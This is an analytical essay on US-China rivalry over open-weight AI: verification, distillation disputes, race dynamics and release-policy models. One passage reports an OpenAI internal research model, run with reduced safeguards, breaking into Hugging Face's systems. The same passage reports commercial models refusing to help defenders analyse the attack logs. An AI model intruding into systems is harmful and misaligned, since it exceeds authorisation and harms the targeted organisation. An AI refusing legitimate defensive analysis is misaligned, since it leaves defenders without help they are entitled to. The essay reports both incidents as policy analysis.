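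Using a model can take even less hardware, such as the sixteen H100s that the PLA requested in May 2025. A few servers are enough for intelligence summaries or a single cyberattack. Compute would become a better clue to a hidden military model if military advantage came to depend on running very large numbers of AI agents at once, which would require whole data centres.

This can make a passed inspection weaker evidence of honesty. Suppose inspectors can look only for large training runs, and the rival's secret is a private adaptation of a published model. States that are hiding something might then pass 85 per cent of the time, and honest states 90 per cent. In the earlier example, a pass would raise the official's belief from 0.53 to only 0.55.

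### A civilian cover that lasted fifteen years

The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme shows how well civilian work can hide a military project. In 1972 Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Soon afterwards it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially worked on vaccines and other civilian biotechnology. Some of that work was real, but Biopreparat also developed weapons for the Soviet military and employed tens of thousands of people (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, 2012).

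Western governments had suspicions, especially after anthrax leaked from a separate military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that plausible. Satellite photographs showed buildings that could have been weapons plants or pharmaceutical factories. The West learned how large Biopreparat's programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. When American and British experts toured four sites in January 1991, their hosts still said the work was civilian. The visit made the experts more suspicious but gave them no conclusive proof.

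Biopreparat had a large staff and many buildings and still kept its main secret for about fifteen years. A team adapting a published AI model needs far fewer people and buildings, and its civilian explanation would be at least as convincing, because the same model does write invoices and repair software. But the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, so the case doesn't show that regular inspection would have failed. It does suggest that people who work on a secret programme can reveal things that don't appear in satellite images.

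### When inspection reveals too much

Governments usually don't welcome inspection, even though it is much more convincing than publication. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why. Monitoring has to reveal enough that a state tempted to cheat would expect its rival to find out, but not so much that the rival could use what it learns to win a war or an arms race. Jervis also noted that inspectors may learn things that would help their own side attack. If the monitoring needed to catch cheating would reveal too much, no agreement is possible.

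In their model, one state can secretly try to arm, and the other rewards it for not doing so. This example uses invented numbers and ignores the model's discount for future payoffs. An attempt to arm reduces the state's payoff by 1, has a 20 per cent chance of success in each period, and adds 30 if it succeeds, so the expected gain is 0.2 × 30 − 1, or 5. The reward for keeping the agreement is worth 10. The state loses this reward if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapon is then obvious, or if the attempt fails and the other side detects it. If the probability of detection is τ, the expected loss is 10 × (0.2 + 0.8τ). The loss is at least 5, enough to deter cheating, when τ is at least 0.375.

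Now suppose the technology is faster to develop, so that an attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success. The required probability of detection rises to about 71 per cent. If any inspection that catches more than 60 per cent of attempts would also reveal dangerous secrets, the two states can make a deal over the slower technology but not the faster one. Privately adapting an AI model takes days or weeks, so it resembles the faster technology.

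Coe and Vaynman apply the model to Iraq, which by 1996 had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Washington took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weaker evidence of a hidden programme than it seems. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they might reveal how weak it was. The great powers did manage to limit battleships, which their spies could count without inspections.

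A secret AI model is much more like the technologies that states have failed to control than like a battleship. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widespread. States accepted intrusive inspections of civilian nuclear sites because those sites revealed little about the rest of their armed forces. They almost never reached an agreement on technologies with both problems, such as cyber weapons and drones. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to have both problems and call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable".

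That may be too pessimistic about large training runs, which are easier to observe than the software they produce. It is more convincing about private adaptations, because ruling them out would require giving American inspectors access to the PLA's internal networks and Chinese inspectors access to the classified systems on which Claude has run. Neither government is likely to agree. Coe and Vaynman would expect the more secretive state to have more to lose from inspection, which suggests that Beijing would refuse first. But American laboratories hold the weights of the world's strongest closed models, so Washington would also have a lot to protect.

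Published weights largely avoid this trade-off because anyone can inspect them without learning anything the developer hasn't already released. This advantage doesn't extend to anything a state withholds.

### Proposals for checking without exposing secrets

Several researchers are trying to reduce the trade-off by designing checks that reveal very little. In one proposal that Belfield describes, auditors send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditors learn whether the chip is in use, but nothing about what it is calculating.

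The most detailed plan is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025), which describes six largely independent ways of checking that states follow rules on large-scale AI development and use. One relies on security features built into AI chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. A state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat several checks at once, so none needs to be perfect. If two independent checks each catch 70 per cent of violations, a violation has a 9 per cent chance of escaping both.

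Baker and colleagues warn that some of the technology their plan relies on doesn't exist yet or hasn't been seriously tested. The plan covers work that uses thousands of high-end chips. A 128-chip fine-tuning project would fall far below that scale, though a whistleblower might still report it, as Pasechnik did with Biopreparat. It is reasonable to expect such a system to catch a secret frontier model eventually, but not to find every private copy of DeepSeek.

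Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules about behaviour instead of capability for technologies that states can't monitor. For example, Washington and Beijing could agree not to use AI to attack each other's hospitals or nuclear command systems, without counting anyone's models. Each side could look for violations from outside, but it would discover them only after the damage was done, and it might not be able to prove who was responsible for a cyberattack. Such rules would therefore do little to reduce the fear of a surprise.

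### What silence can reveal

A state that suddenly stops publishing may reveal more than one that never published. In early 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched foreign journals in a university library in Voronezh for responses to his work on nuclear fission. He found none, and saw that American physicists had stopped publishing on the subject altogether. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project (Holloway, *Stalin and the Bomb*, 1994).

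Flyorov was right about the bomb, but the lack of published papers was weaker evidence than it looks in hindsight. American physicists began voluntarily withholding papers in 1940, two years before the army took charge of the bomb project, because they feared helping Germany. They might have done the same even if their own government had never built a bomb. The Soviet government also had better evidence, since its spies had already obtained British documents about a uranium bomb.

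Chinese developers are holding back more than they used to, and for similar reasons. Moonshot weakened Kimi's hacking skills, MiniMax is reserving some of M4's for selected institutions, and Ma reports that DeepSeek has set stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. The government has considered going further, and in July 2026 officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to China's top models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In October, however, an account linked to the state broadcaster assured AI companies that they could carry on with commercialisation "as usual", according to Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026).

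In the earlier example, 20 per cent of honest states and 30 per cent of concealing ones would not allow publication, so a refusal would lower the official's belief in the rival's honesty from 0.50 to 0.40. If fears of cyberattacks led 60 per cent of honest states and 65 per cent of concealing ones to hold models back, a refusal would lower it only to 0.48. The more common it becomes to withhold models for safety, the less a rival can infer from it. But American officials could no longer test the best Chinese models and would have to guess how good they were.

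Silence would be more suspicious if it were narrower and less well explained. If Chinese laboratories kept publishing models but their leading security researchers disappeared from conferences, or if a company bought thousands of chips and launched nothing, American analysts would have reason to look more closely. Chinese analysts have less to compare against. Anthropic has never published Claude's weights, so they learn almost nothing when it withholds them again. They would learn more if the company stopped reporting how well its models can hack.

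## Have open releases been taken as a sign of goodwill?

American officials have rarely taken Chinese open releases as a sign of goodwill. The decision to publish a model might be evidence of friendly intentions, even if the published model can't rule out a hidden one. But it would have to be a decision that a hostile government was less likely to allow than a friendly one, and Chinese releases mostly fail that test.

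### Who decides, and what publication costs

Chinese companies seem to make most of the decisions about open release. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, find no evidence that the Chinese state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough. They think the favourable response abroad then persuaded Beijing to support open publication. The debate at Alibaba looks like an ordinary company argument rather than part of a diplomatic campaign. According to Chinese media reports cited by Cheung and Wang, the technical team wanted to publish weights in full, while managers cared more about revenue from paid access.

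The Chinese government has contributed mainly by allowing open releases and publicizing them. Two days after Kimi K3 launched, the Beijing municipal government celebrated it in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that the Chinese government still allowed such a capable model to be open. Its permission is some evidence of goodwill, since it could have refused, but it may simply want Chinese companies to succeed.

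The cost of publishing a model is easy to overstate. Kotasthane and colleagues cite an estimate that training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 costs about $200 million, but a company spends that whether or not it publishes. By publishing, it gives up control and loses customers who run the model themselves or rent it from another company. Zixuan Li, a director at Z.ai, says in ChinaTalk's *The Z.ai Playbook* that customers often ask why they should pay for Z.ai's own service. The company has tried to win them over with faster responses, search tools and a coding subscription.

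Open release may pay for itself if a company has a large cloud business. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34 per cent in the year to September 2025, and Kotasthane and colleagues attribute much of that growth to developers running the company's free Qwen models on its servers.

A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that open release poses little security risk to China. Few people have enough computing power to use the largest models in a way that would threaten China, and the only country that does, the United States, already has better models. If the engineer is right, Beijing could regard Washington as an enemy and still have little reason to stop a release.

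### Why Chinese companies publish

Many accounts of why Chinese companies release open models begin with a shortage of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power, according to Cheung and Wang. A company that publishes its weights lets others run the model on their own servers, which leaves more of its own chips for training. Tech Policy Press also points to the difficulty of serving users and training the next model with the same limited supply.

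Kotasthane and colleagues call this explanation a myth. They note that Alibaba, which has China's largest cloud infrastructure, publishes the most models, and that Meta published Llama without facing any export controls. They also cite reports of idle capacity at Chinese cloud providers. This shows that a shortage can't be the only motive, but "myth" is too strong. The same paper reports that Chinese cloud providers have faced pressure to raise their prices, which doesn't suggest a large surplus. Companies with few chips can also have different reasons for publishing than companies with plenty.

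Z.ai gives more commercial reasons for its own choice to publish weights. Its flagship model was closed in 2024, but DeepSeek's success with R1 showed that a company could become famous by publishing its weights and still earn money from services. Li adds that a Chinese company has to be open to be accepted in the American market, because "people just don't accept your API". American customers want their data to stay in the United States, so they run the weights on their own chips or use an American host.

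Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said in March 2024 that a company with a leading model would probably be irrational to publish it, and that laggards were more likely to do so. By August 2025 Moonshot was publishing its own models, and Yang described the decision as a mixture of belief and strategy. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese company 01.AI, says of Chinese developers, "They cannot win on a closed-source basis, so they share."

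Publishing a model's weights also helps Chinese chipmakers. Huawei's engineers can adjust their chips and software to run a popular model well without waiting for its developer. Liang says it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, so Huawei has a lot to gain from better software.

Influence in developing countries gives the Chinese government another reason to approve of open releases. Twenty-nine countries joined a new Chinese-led AI organisation, WAICO, in July 2026. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries that adopt free Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards that come with them, an approach he calls "using technology to carry rules". USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, adds that wide use of open models produces improvements, which attract more users.

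Some developers say they simply want to share. Li calls contributing to research Z.ai's top priority. Liang said in 2024 that open source was "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and that it earned DeepSeek respect. He said this before R1 made DeepSeek famous, so it is a little more convincing than the same remark would be now.

Most of these motives would appeal to a hostile government as much as to a peaceful one:

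| Motive | Would a hostile government have it too? |
|---|---|
| Shortage of chips | Yes, because publication frees domestic chips for other work |
| Revenue and reputation | Yes, if it wants strong technology companies |
| Better Chinese chips | Yes, and perhaps more so, since it would expect to lose foreign supplies |
| Influence in developing countries | Yes |
| A wish to share | Probably less, but the people who express this wish mostly work for companies |

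American officials therefore have good reason not to infer much about Beijing's intentions from a release. Their public statements suggest they haven't, although they have drawn other conclusions.

### The reactions to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, technology shares lost roughly $1 trillion in value, according to Kotasthane and colleagues. The American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "a profound gift to the world" and, within days, "AI's Sputnik moment". Both remarks can be sincere, since an engineer can be grateful for a free model and alarmed that a rival country could build it.

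Officials mostly reacted to the second point. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, though he said cheaper AI could be good. His AI adviser, David Sacks, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, as Just Security recounts. In April 2025 the House select committee on China went further, calling DeepSeek a profound threat to national security. Part of the committee's concern was that the DeepSeek app sends users' data to China, which users can avoid by downloading the weights and running the model themselves.

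The official reaction to Kimi K3 was faster and harsher. On 22 July 2026, six days after the launch, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. The State Department official Jacob Helberg called the alleged distillation "a heist". Chow (2026) notes in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios gave no evidence that Fable's outputs had been used in Kimi K3.

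Kratsios objected to how Moonshot had built the model, not to its publication. In the same post, he said that the United States strongly supported open-weight models and legitimate distillation.

Analysts were worried about capability too. In *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026), Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, says Kimi K3 surprised Washington because many people had expected China to need months longer, or more than a year, to get so close. He names cyber capability as one of the main fears. AISI and CAISI had by then published fairly reassuring results from their hacking tests of Kimi K3, but these covered only one skill and could not settle worries about how far China would get in the next year.

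A strong public model can also make people more suspicious about private ones. After Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it was "quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good". According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, much of the argument is about the risk of a future surprise. Stamos had no evidence of a secret model, but he is right that a release shows only the minimum a country can build.

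American businesses were more welcoming. Nvidia's chief executive said the United States should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, so it has an interest in their success. By late July, nearly 200 American start-ups had urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

In both cases, officials became more alarmed, first mainly about competition and later about security and theft as well. Their public statements may not fully reflect their private beliefs. The United States was also negotiating with China over trade and technology in 2026, and officials may have sounded alarmed to strengthen their bargaining position. But nobody in the administration publicly treated Kimi K3 as a friendly gesture.

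### The dispute over distillation

According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University describes how researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, used another OpenAI model to translate them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen further on the resulting 10,750 examples. This practice, called distillation, is legal and common. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competitors, and they accuse Chinese companies of doing so on a huge scale through disguised accounts.

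The American government has increasingly taken up the companies' complaint. In April 2026 a White House memo alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", which the Chinese embassy called "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports the agencies' claim that the six had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' strategy.

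Ten billion tokens would be only 0.1% of a ten-trillion-token training run, so distillation using billions of tokens can't have replaced ordinary pre-training. It could still matter a great deal in later training, when a few thousand good examples can improve a skill, as the Shanghai researchers hoped. The volume alone doesn't show whether the agencies are right about the "core".

Kotasthane and colleagues cite evidence that Kimi K3 sometimes identifies itself as Claude. This suggests that the model was trained on answers collected from Claude, but it could also result from training on the many Claude answers posted online.

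A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied to Kratsios by joking that his company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, the time between Fable 5's public release on 1 July and Kimi K3's launch. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also quotes researchers who called the accusation "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that a model's output isn't copyrighted. Xian is right that nobody could pre-train such a large model in that time. But this doesn't rule out some distillation late in training, because fine-tuning can take much less time and Fable 5 had already had users in June, before Anthropic temporarily withdrew it.

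In *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, published on 27 July, China's commerce ministry said that the charges had no factual basis and were a form of "AI hegemonism". It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET notes in its translation of the statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, that the ministry was rejecting the accusation while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries.

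The second reply has some support. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at Ai2, said in the ChinaTalk interview with Li that he distils from several Chinese models. However, Chinese developers often publish their models under licences that allow distillation, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it. The charge of a double standard is fair when American officials describe distillation in general as theft, but weaker when they object to fake accounts and broken terms of service.

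After the September advisory, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation. Stan (2026) complains in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that she didn't address any of the allegations about particular companies. Mao had said she hadn't read the reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026). In a longer answer the same day, MOFCOM called distillation a neutral technique and threatened countermeasures, but it didn't discuss individual companies either.

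Chinese officials were more flexible in private. AsiaOne reports that when US Commerce Department officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no specific commitments.

The dispute makes it harder for later releases to look generous. An American official who believes that Moonshot copied Claude will think the next Kimi model gives away someone else's property. Unlike evidence of capability alone, the alleged copying may also lead the official to trust Beijing less, especially if the intelligence agencies are right that the Chinese government knew about it.

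Distillation also affects how officials interpret a model's quality. One US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Chan agrees with them, arguing that a model as close to the frontier as Kimi K3 requires real talent and resources. If the official is right, American companies can slow their Chinese competitors by better guarding their models' outputs.

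*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from editing their conversation history in ways that could help them extract a model's reasoning. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed that date. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. This is some of the best evidence that distillation matters to at least one Chinese developer, though it comes from one anonymous source. If GLM-5.5 is excellent anyway, the claim that distillation is the core of Z.ai's strategy will be harder to defend. Any further delay will be difficult to interpret, because a new American rule on overseas chips, in force since 19 November,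 could also contribute to it.

### How American closure looks from China

Beijing describes American restrictions as an attempt to keep other countries behind. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry accuses Washington of protecting a monopoly in computing power and data. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (2026), a reporter asks about an article in The Economist that called Chinese open-source AI a trap. Lin replies that China opposes "technological blockade" but doesn't directly answer the charge.

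Chinese officials also argue that Washington uses security as an excuse for exclusion. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so this complaint easily extends to AI safety. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule, later rescinded, that would have required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the strongest closed models. China's commerce ministry accused the administration of stretching the concept of national security and abusing export controls.

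In June 2026 the United States ordered that foreign nationals be cut off from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which made Beijing's complaint easier to believe. As written, the order applied by nationality, so a London hospital's security team would have lost access while an American criminal kept it. But the concern behind the order was real, because models that are good at hacking do help attackers. Beijing's complaint is also less convincing because Chinese officials have discussed restricting foreign access to China's best models.

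There is much less evidence of how Chinese officials see American open releases. Li mentions Llama first when he lists companies that contribute to research by publishing their models, which suggests that at least one Chinese competitor saw Meta's releases as a contribution. Yang's remark about laggards suggests a less flattering interpretation, that a company publishes because it is behind.

Chinese officials also have grounds to see American openness as a bid for influence. According to CSET, both governments' AI action plans call for open models, which have become part of each country's soft power, its ability to influence others by attraction. The American plan, published in July 2025, says that open models have "geostrategic value" and should be "founded on American values". That language gives Chinese officials as much reason to be suspicious of Amazon's Ergo as American officials have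 to be suspicious of Kimi.

### Trust among users and scientists

Perhaps suspicion between governments matters less if open models build trust among the many people who use and study them. Kotasthane and colleagues cite a study in which Chinese open models' share of use on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, rose from 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent a year later. Developers have built over 200,000 models on Qwen, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, and Singapore's national AI programme has used it.

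These figures measure use, and people can use a model without trusting the company or country behind it. As Li's remark about the American market shows, Z.ai's American customers want the weights because they won't send their data to Z.ai. Lambert said his institute couldn't sign up for Z.ai's service either, although he was happy to train on the outputs of Chinese models. In these cases, openness reduces the need to trust the developer.

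Open release may not build trust for every kind of work. Kotasthane and colleagues expect Chinese companies to face a trust deficit abroad when they sell agents, which need passwords and permission to act for the user. A customer who runs an agent's weights on their own computers still has to worry about how the model behaves once it has the passwords.

Evidence of trust between scientists is slightly stronger. Li says publishing gives Z.ai a chance to join the conversation among leading researchers, many of them in the United States. When Kratsios accused Moonshot, several researchers publicly defended it, and some praised Kimi K3's technical innovations. They could do so partly because Moonshot had explained some of its work, though their defence also relied on the lack of evidence from the White House.

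Cheap models gave the start-ups enough reason to lobby for access, whatever they thought of Beijing. Their lobbying may still have made a ban harder for Washington to impose. Zhou reports that by mid-October the United States hadn't put any Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation. It is unclear whether the lobbying helped, and it didn't prevent the new restrictions on overseas chips a month later.

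## Does publishing models slow the race between the two states or speed it up?

Publishing a model changes what both countries can do, whatever their officials think of the publisher's motives. It can help a weaker developer catch up and shorten the time that only the leader has a capability. It also gives both sides the same tools for attack and defence. Any of these effects can reassure one government and alarm the other.

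### What publication spreads, and to whom

How much publishing a model helps a follower catch up depends on who publishes it. Chinese developers and PLA researchers once built on American weights, but the strongest open weights are now Chinese. Kimi K3.1 Pro gives OpenAI and Anthropic little they don't already have, and Moonshot would have the model's abilities whether or not it published the weights. The release mainly helps everyone else, including Moonshot's Chinese competitors, weaker American developers and third countries. This reassures a state that fears having no AI comparable to its rival's, but it worries the leading state, whose officials see the followers getting closer and don't know how far they will advance.

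The leader's head start has shrunk. AISI estimated that open-weight models were six to ten months behind closed ones at hacking for most of 2025, and four to seven months behind by July 2026. A short lead should reassure the country that is behind, since its rival has less time to exploit an ability nobody else has. But the leading government, if it expects to lose its advantage within months, has a reason to use it now or to hurry the next model.

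The effect of shared tools depends on whether defenders can use them in time. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to one of its own internal research models, which it was testing with reduced safeguards. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but commercial models refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. A Chinese open model thus helped an American company investigate an attack by an American closed model, although nobody has tested whether another model would have done as well.

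Attackers can download GLM-5.2 too, but defenders can sometimes fix a software flaw within days. Biological defences are slower to develop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in The Decoder that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defences would take years even in the best case. Shared tools reduce fear if both states can fix their weaknesses faster than the other can exploit them. Otherwise, they increase it.

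### Bostrom on openness and close races

The philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed these trade-offs in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), before open-weight models became important. The paper mostly discusses publishing source code and research, but much of its argument applies to weights.

He expects openness to do good in the short run, because software costs almost nothing to copy and publication spreads existing techniques to more people. He lists military uses among the areas to watch, but doesn't think they outweigh the benefits. The effect over a few years is less clear. A rule that forced every company to publish might reduce investment, because companies would struggle to profit from their ideas. He thinks progress would more plausibly speed up if one developer chose to be open, as DeepSeek and Moonshot have.

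In the long run, he worries most about the period around the arrival of AI far more capable than people. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them will be close to the front. The leader then can't pause without risking its lead. Suppose making a finished system safe takes another six months. A developer with a year's lead can do the work and stay ahead, but one with a three-month lead would have to let a less careful competitor pass. A close race also rules out safety measures that make a system slower or weaker. A safe system that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one would be useful only to a developer with a comfortable lead.

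Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind in early December 2026 by Raschka's measure, so Anthropic could not pause for six months and count on staying ahead of Moonshot. But American competitors would be its first concern. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which models the release race between companies, finds that the leading developer's median frontier release comes one week after a rival's. The leader could not pause safely even if every Chinese company stopped publishing.

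Bostrom's argument also implies that the United States could keep its lead despite openness, because publishing algorithms makes hardware more important and the United States has far more of it than China.

He also sees benefits in a closer race. A small group would be less likely to monopolise advanced AI. Many people were already worried about such a monopoly when *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) responded to an early version of his paper. And if developers expect to share in the benefits even when they lose, they have less reason to rush and should find it easier to cooperate.

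That last benefit requires a lasting commitment. Bostrom considers a compromise in which a developer is open early on, when secrets would leak anyway, and closes when the dangerous stage arrives. He points out that a developer who keeps the option to close can't credibly promise to share the results. Open-weight companies are in this position. Moonshot can't take back Kimi K3.1 Pro, but nothing obliges it to publish its next model.

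Bostrom tentatively concludes that a closer race would, on balance, make the arrival of advanced AI more dangerous. He still thinks developers should share safety techniques freely.

### Whom does withholding delay?

The case for keeping a model closed is weaker if rivals soon get something similar by another route. Commey's paper models this possibility. A developer already has a model that is useful for both attack and defence, and a planner who cares about society as a whole compares four choices:

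- controlled access, in which the developer keeps the weights and decides who may use the model
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model early and everyone else gets it later
- immediate publication with safeguards
- immediate publication with minimal restrictions

Three groups respond. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a foreign intelligence agency, can look for a substitute by stealing a model, distilling one, doing their own research or using another country's release. They can also strip safeguards from published weights. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many organisations that maintain and protect software.

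If the developer withholds the model, each group waits a random time for a substitute. Adversaries find one at a constant rate of λ_S a year and defenders at a rate of λ_D, so the average waits are 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D. The probability that a group still has no substitute after t years is exp(−λt). Publication removes the wait, so the capability it adds for a group by that date is

q × exp(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group.

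In the paper's baseline, λ_S is 0.95 and λ_D is 0.70, so adversaries wait an average of about 13 months for a withheld capability and defenders about 17. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it adds 0.39 units of capability for adversaries after a year and 0.50 for defenders. With the paper's own values for usefulness, 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders, the gains are 0.43 and 0.47. In both cases, defenders lose more capability than adversaries do when the model is withheld. Commey also proves that whenever λ_S is larger than λ_D, withholding gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders over the whole future, with later years counting for less.

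A defender-first window does better if defenders work quickly. Suppose that selected defenders finish deploying protection at a rate of μ a year and that the window lasts τ years. The chance that they finish before the adversary finds a substitute and before the window closes is

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The table uses a one-year window and the paper's baseline μ of 2.5, or about five months on average. The six-month and three-month rows are illustrations, chosen because they are close to the measured lags in hacking and general capability.

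| Adversary's average wait for a substitute | Capability publication adds for the adversary after a year | Capability it adds for other defenders | Chance that selected defenders finish first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 months (paper's baseline) | 0.39 | 0.50 | 70% |
| 6 months | 0.14 | 0.50 | 55% |
| 3 months | 0.02 | 0.50 | 38% |

The faster the rival can match a model on its own, the less it gains from publication and the less defenders can rely on a head start. However, the lag between two models differs from the time a particular agency or hospital needs to get one working. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, and the PLA could presumably get these more easily than a small hospital could.

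Commey also calculates how quickly an adversary must be able to obtain the capability without publication for publishing to be better than controlled access. In a simplified version of the model, the threshold rate is ρθ/(1 − θ), where ρ is the discount rate, 0.35 in the baseline. θ is the net loss from publishing if the adversary had no other route to the capability, divided by the harm the adversary would do with permanent access. If other benefits of publication offset 40 per cent of that harm, θ is 0.6, and publication is better whenever the adversary's average wait is under 23 months. If they offset only 10 per cent, the wait has to be under four months. If they offset none of it, publication is never better, however short the wait.

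When a rival state already has an equivalent model, the rival's capability doesn't affect the comparison, so the planner weighs better defence and wider use against opportunistic misuse and lasting harm. With the baseline values, publishing with safeguards adds 0.26 a year in general benefits and 0.21 a year in harm from misuse, plus a one-off loss equivalent to 0.13 a year. Publishing is therefore worthwhile if it improves defence by more than about 0.08 a year. Keeping the model closed can still be right, but only because it denies the model to criminals and other opportunists, who have almost no other way to get it.

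In the full model, the best choice at the baseline is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, narrowly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. Commey then tries 2,048 combinations of inputs. Publication with safeguards is best in 44 per cent of them, a defender-first window in 31 per cent, controlled access in 18 per cent and minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. Controlled access is best in only 2.5 per cent of the combinations with the lowest opportunistic misuse, but in 38 per cent of those with the highest.

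These percentages depend on ranges that Commey chose, so they aren't probabilities. With wider ranges, publication with safeguards and controlled access almost tie, at 33 and 32 per cent. Researchers haven't measured the key inputs, such as how long defenders take to turn access into protection. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a related game about when to release a model, has the same problem and estimates AI capabilities by asking a panel of language models.

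A more important limit for relations between Washington and Beijing is that each group in the model decides how hard to look for a substitute without reacting to what the others do. In reality, a state that is shut out may spend more on catching up. The model can therefore show which groups withholding delays, but not whether it speeds up the race.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic did something close to the first half of Commey's defender-first policy. Under Project Glasswing, it gave large American firms access to Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software and in open-source software. Anthropic's terms already barred companies controlled from China or Russia from using any of its models.

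In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) used this split to estimate how access affected the number of software flaws disclosed. The study, published in November, draws on 177,104 flaws that became public between January 2024 and October 2026. It mainly compares 13 firms with access, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei and Lenovo. Mosk calculated the proportional change in each group's monthly disclosures from the six months before the launch to the six months after it. The difference between the two changes is the estimated effect of access. This estimate is valid only if disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups. The groups had followed similar trends before the launch, and repeating the calculation with a pretend launch date a year earlier showed no effect.

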